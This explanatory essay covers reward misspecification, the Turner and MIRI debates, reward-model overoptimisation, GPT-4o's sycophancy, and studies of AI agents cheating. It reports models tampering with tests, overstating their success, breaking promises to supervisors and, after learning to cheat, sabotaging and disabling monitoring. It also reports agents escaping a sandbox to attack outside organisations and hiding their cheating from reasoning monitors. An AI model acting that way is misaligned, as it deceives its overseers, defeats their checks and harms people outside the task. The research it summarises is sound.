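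Turner argues that developers who select for high reward shouldn't assume they will get reward-seekers, because evolution selected for genetic fitness and didn't produce organisms that value it. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching red doors. An ideal agent like AIXI maximises reward by definition, but Turner doubts that trained systems are approaching that ideal. He concludes that researchers should stop looking for a U that is safe to maximise and instead study which motives training instils.

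Turner also doubts that Goodhart's curse threatens every imperfect goal. He cares about his brother, presumably with some errors about what his brother values, but doesn't expect that he would ruin his brother's life if he became far more intelligent. He knows that rating a huge number of plans and picking the top one would select for his own mistakes, so he wouldn't choose that way. He expects a thoughtful agent to limit its own search, rather than need a limit imposed from outside as in a quantiliser.

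Turner wrote this argument as a dialogue with an imagined Yudkowsky, who replies that people don't search hard enough to suffer the worst of the curse, and that evolution selected heavily for care for relatives. The first reply has some force, because the example is evidence that imperfect care can be harmless at human levels of search, while the disagreement is about much higher levels. Turner's agent must also care enough about V itself to distrust its own ratings, and it is an open question whether training would produce that kind of care.

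### Whether more reinforcement learning brings the maximiser back

Turner's account describes how reward shapes a network, but it doesn't rule out a network that learns to plan for reward. Critics have pointed out that a training algorithm that doesn't plan could still produce a network that does, as in Hubinger and colleagues' model. Turner noted that broad training could make planning for reward more likely. If a system learns to write sonnets and solve mazes, each task reinforces its own motives, but thinking about what earns reward could help with both.

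One of Turner's original arguments was that a system couldn't come to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet have learned what reward was. This argument is weaker for language models because, before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on text about reward and AI systems that pursue it. Turner has since withdrawn the argument and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a system that tampers with its reward and reliably chooses reward over finishing its task when it can't have both.

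It is hard to test whether a model is pursuing what its developers intend or the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, because both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, changed what models believed about these preferences. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They used training because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test.

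Researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in a run of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, which it then turned out to need for its task.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
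|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With more training, the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it predicted the grader would favour. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. The model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, but its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely become more responsive to authority in general.

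The finding supports the reply that heavier reinforcement learning brings systems closer to the picture Turner rejects. It doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake, since the method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The trend also varied between evaluations, and the models were unfinished versions from a single training run. The finding doesn't contradict Turner's prediction, because breaking a promise to finish a task is not tampering with the reward.

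Errors in U matter even when a system doesn't tamper with its reward. A model that works out what its grader rewards has an incentive to exploit the grader's mistakes, as Goodhart's curse describes. Even a perfect grader wouldn't make such a model safe, because the grader's approval can't guide the model when no grader is present.

### Barnett's challenge to MIRI

Language models might already be evidence that training can instil good motives. This possibility led to a long argument in October 2023 about what MIRI had predicted. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should now consider alignment easier than they once did.

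Barnett says MIRI's researchers expected two separate problems: specifying a function that captures what people value, and getting an AI to care about that function. He thinks GPT-4 nearly solved the first, because people could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good, and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. This takes more than understanding human values, since a system could understand them and still stay silent or lie about them. Barnett doesn't accuse the researchers of predicting that AI would lack that understanding. GPT-4 also did what users meant by their instructions, so he didn't expect its successors to carry out an instruction to a harmful extreme, as Mickey's broom did when it flooded the workshop.

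Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was getting values into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of those values matters because it makes them a small target. Soares had likewise described most of the problem as pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. But he conceded that one possible reason for pessimism, that an AI might develop with hardly any exposure to humanity, doesn't apply to language models.

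Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued that it should be harder to make a system care about human welfare than understand it. Reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, he said, because faulty reasoning about psychology will probably hurt its work in other subjects too, but a system that cares less about human welfare needn't be any worse at astrophysics. One commenter objected that training can bite back on anything its designers penalise, including bad behaviour. Bensinger replied that a system with an unrelated goal could still behave as its designers wished if it believed that doing so would serve its own goal. Their disagreement is therefore about deceptive alignment, which GPT-4's good answers can't settle.

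### What the early papers support

MIRI's 2014 and 2015 papers discuss both difficulties. Soares opens the 2015 paper by warning that a machine will act as programmed, but that the program may fit human intentions poorly. He argues in one section that valuable goals can't be specified directly, and later writes that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "is no easy task". These passages, and the 2014 agenda's rejection of goals written out by hand, support Barnett's claim that MIRI treated specification as a hard problem in its own right.

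But both papers also use the contraception analogy to distinguish understanding an intention from acting on it. Soares anticipated something like Barnett's observation when he wrote that a system with a good model of people might already have the information to tell that brains matter more than the breeze, if someone asked it the right question. He thought the trouble would be designing the system to use that information "in exactly the right way". MIRI's researchers are therefore right that their argument never depended on machines failing to understand.

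Their claim is weaker if they mean that the early papers were about inner alignment in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. In most of the 2015 examples, the machine pursues the goal it was given or learned from its data, and disaster follows because that goal is wrong. The passage about passing tests is closer to inner alignment, but Soares doesn't use it to explain how training produces goals. Bensinger acknowledged in the discussion that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment. He and Yudkowsky also hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early.

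Barnett's evidence therefore bears on part of the original case. Language models have made it much easier to obtain a judgement about an ordinary outcome. But people have checked these judgements mainly on situations they can imagine. If a powerful optimiser used the judgements as U, they would be one more learned proxy, subject to Goodhart's curse.

A year later, Barnett restated the argument with less emphasis on history. He wrote that around 2015 people commonly expected an AI to pursue a flawed goal rigidly to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually act on what users mean. Because this concerns what the models do, it is relevant to whether they care about what people want as well as whether they understand it. Vojta Kovarik, a participant in the 2023 discussion, granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the difficulty was always to make powerful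 systems care robustly, so that their good behaviour would survive new situations and much stronger optimisation. If he is right, ordinary good behaviour is welcome but only weak evidence of robust caring, and the o3 result shows how good behaviour can depend on what a model believes about its grader.

### MIRI's turn to policy and the 2025 book

By the time of this dispute, MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about technical work. Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that the success of deep learning was a large setback for alignment, because it is hard to see how a trained network works, and that the importance of language models was only a small step in the other direction. He didn't want to put a model's predictions of what people would say about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather instil properties such as corrigibility and low impact, which he thought human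 writing does little to teach because people don't have those values themselves.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would have to stop the race to build more powerful systems. Its 2014 agenda had called for developing the theory before building such systems. The agent foundations team, which had continued that theoretical work, left MIRI later in 2024.

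Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's argument relies more on inner misalignment than on badly written goals. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and the resulting goals may be only loosely connected to what the training rewarded. In one of the book's comparisons, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented artificial sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with present methods would pursue goals nobody chose and would kill everyone in doing so.

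The sweetener example shows that a goal can drift from what produced it, which Turner also accepts, but not how far a trained system's goals would drift from human welfare. The argument's conclusion also requires that almost any such drift would be fatal and that nobody could correct the system in time. Grace disputes the first of these requirements, which is the claim that value is fragile.

In 2026 MIRI is campaigning for an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence. Its remaining technical research is largely about how such an agreement could work, including how countries could check each other's compliance. MIRI doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares hope a halt would give people time to find a safer route, and they suggest making human researchers more intelligent first as one option.

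## Evidence from trained AI systems

Researchers can measure how V changes as U rises without first determining what a trained system is pursuing. But measuring V is expensive if it takes thousands of human judgements, so in 2022 researchers at OpenAI used a second AI model in place of human judges.

### A learned reward that keeps rising

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs written by a language model. They then trained smaller reward models, some with only 3 million parameters, to predict those labels. Here U is a smaller model's score for an answer, and V is the gold model's score. The researchers optimised a language model for U, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both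 scores.

U kept rising, while V rose, peaked and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, the curves that fitted V best were

best-of-*n*: V = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: V = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here V is measured relative to the original model's average. A larger α means a bigger gain from optimising, and a larger β means errors in U overtake that gain sooner. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the curve is easy to calculate. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

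| Samples (*n*) | KL divergence | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

V falls slowly after the peak because each extra unit of KL divergence requires nearly three times as many samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

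Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors can't simply be normal and independent of V, since V would then have kept rising.

Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no more V for the same divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

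They also compared language models of two sizes. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but V peaked at almost the same divergence for both models, and the gap between U and V was almost the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable model always exploits a faulty reward faster, but the larger model had only 6 billion parameters.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. They measured V as how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

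Developers would like to predict where the peak will come. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which seeks more accurate formulas, notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. In both experiments, V also came from another model, so they show that optimising a learned copy can lose what the original measured, but not that people's own judgements follow the same curve.

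### Approval, engagement and welfare

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, known as sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

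OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Here U was the new mixture, and V was what would serve users over time.

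The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial had the same fault as the training signal, since both depended on whether people liked the answers at the time. In the story about tanks, the held-back photographs also failed as a test because they shared the fault of the training photographs.

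Neither account measures how much harm the update did. The diagnosis is also tentative, because OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the new signal. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should be a better proxy. But it would not have helped Alice, whose assistant changed her standards until she was satisfied with a bad diet.

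*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, examined Twitter's ranking algorithm, which selected posts that users were likely to engage with, for example by liking or sharing them. Here U was engagement and V was users' stated preferences. The algorithm's feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents than a feed that showed the newest posts first. Users said that this hostile content made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

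The researchers also tried ranking posts by stated preferences. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their views. If hearing other opinions is good for people, stated preferences are an imperfect proxy for their welfare too.

A documented case from medicine is much like the tank story. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, cites a 2018 study of models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models raised their scores by recognising scans from hospitals with higher rates of pneumonia, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Here U was accuracy on the training scans and V was correct diagnosis.

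Other errors have been harmless. Rogero also describes how OpenAI tried to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality using a reward model that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained newer models on some of the resulting answers, and several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively.

### Agents that cheat

Most recent evidence of reward hacking comes from AI agents that write software. U is usually the result of an automated check, such as a set of tests the code must pass, and V is whether the code does its job. An agent can cheat, for instance by finding the answers or interfering with the tests.

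Earlier systems exploited flaws in their proxy objectives more or less by accident. One system steering a simulated boat learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses, instead of finishing its race. Rogero argues that recent cases look more deliberate, because models often discuss how to fool the check in the notes they write while working.

Telling a model not to cheat may achieve little. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, with or without "Please do not cheat" in its instructions. The rate was 95% when the instructions asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended, and no wording tested brought it below 70%.

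The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity exercises in 2026. The proxy, U, was obtaining a hidden piece of text, and the intended goal, V, was obtaining it by hacking only the permitted targets. An AI monitor read the full record of each run and flagged anything outside the rules. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The rates for the later GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.4% and 12.6%, so there was no clear trend across OpenAI's models.

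AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models would not have reliably revealed those cases. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models often failed to admit cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows much larger differences. It gives agents ordinary tasks and reports how often each of 20 models cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that deleted a large file another team was still using. In this example, U was the amount of space freed in shared storage, while V also included leaving other people's work alone.

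| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact order near the top is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Newer models being better doesn't fully explain the difference either. Gray Swan dates its reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen five days apart in November, yet GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

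Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reward hacking is the inevitable result of compressing what people want into a simple score. For example, a sound proof and a convincing fake may get the same score. This explains well why opportunities to cheat keep appearing. But Gray Swan's results suggest that how often models take them is far from fixed, and AISI likewise thinks this depends heavily on how developers train a model, as well as on what the model can do.

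### Whether cheating leads to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to cheat on coding tests can make a model behave badly elsewhere, which makes the cheating a more serious problem. They taught a model about possible cheats by training it on invented documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The proxy U was passing the tests, and the true goal V was solving the tasks honestly.

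The model's behaviour got worse on all six of the researchers' tests for other misconduct, such as sabotage, disabling monitoring and cooperating with malicious people, at about the point when it began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts. When the researchers penalised cheating in a comparison run on the same tasks, the other misconduct did not increase. The documents did not make the model behave worse before it learned to cheat, so they were not the cause.

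Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so training no longer rewards it for breaking rules. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and that later work has found gaps in the method.

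Attempts to repeat the main result have had mixed success. AISI trained four open models in a similar way. The evidence of cheating was consistent, but the wider misconduct appeared only in some models and runs. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misconduct. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a more varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats themselves.

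Both models learned to cheat and did so more often on some tasks unlike those in training. But their scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed close to zero, apart from one fault that Kimi already had. The researchers also tried to provoke wider misconduct by telling a model during training that cheating was terrible and then rewarding it for cheating. This did not change its scores on the other tests.

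Yudelson and Ivanov think that their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general desire for reward. In new situations, the models often tried the first trick they came up with and then gave up. One possible reason for the difference from Anthropic's result is that documents describing the cheats make a model more likely to treat cheating as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too narrow. The three studies show that learning to cheat can lead to wider misconduct, but whether it does depends on details of the training that researchers have not yet identified.

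Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents heard that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

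Rejecting cheats helped only partly, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem with no earlier work to copy, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. It is therefore risky to assume that a group of agents will cheat at the same rate as a single agent.

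### Harm outside the tests

The most serious incident so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks. The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. U was the test score, and V was a measure of hacking ability obtained without cheating or putting outsiders at risk. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Axios reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing frontier risks, called the incident the "first true AI safety incident".

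Rogero's account shows that OpenAI had an opportunity to prevent it. For more than two months, OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the models' access, repaired the weaknesses and carried on training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attacks soon followed. The Arbital article on the nearest unblocked strategy predicts this result when designers forbid one route and leave the goal unchanged.

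In ordinary use the harm is usually much smaller. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which an AI model sorted by type and severity. Only 6% involve reward hacking, while far more involve agents doing more than users asked. Nearly four in five incidents caused either no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about striking failures than dull ones, so the figures don't measure how often agents do harm.

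The research group Transluce avoided the second problem by examining records of real coding sessions. It looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and found that both were common. It judged the behaviour flagrant or highly consequential in nearly 2% of the records.

### Cheating by more capable systems

These results may not extend to much stronger systems, because the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites two groups of researchers who found that they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third group who found the opposite. In June 2026 METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on its set of software tasks. By December its successors had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the models improved,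 but it suggests that greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to heavy cheating.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models may find cheats that are harder to detect and more damaging. Even if a new model cheated half as often, the expected harm would be five times as great if each instance did ten times the damage.

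The experiments also cover only a small part of the range that the theorems describe. Gao and colleagues' curve shows that V can fall under ordinary amounts of optimisation, as it also did with the maximisers in Carey's simulated tasks, but it doesn't show how far V would fall under much stronger optimisation. A formula that fits up to a KL divergence of 10 could fail well before 100, and the results for heavy-tailed errors show how much can depend on extreme cases that nobody has sampled. Experiments on trained systems have not yet shown that a small error in U leads to the worst possible V, and no system tested has been powerful enough to rule this out.

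OpenAI could correct GPT-4o within days because the flattery was obvious and the previous version was still available. Neither condition is certain to hold for a stronger system. Some models already identify which benchmark they are being tested on, and such a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps catch cheating, but if developers include the monitor's verdict in the training reward, models can learn to keep cheating without revealing it in that reasoning. A lower measured rate of cheating may then reflect either less cheating or worse detection.
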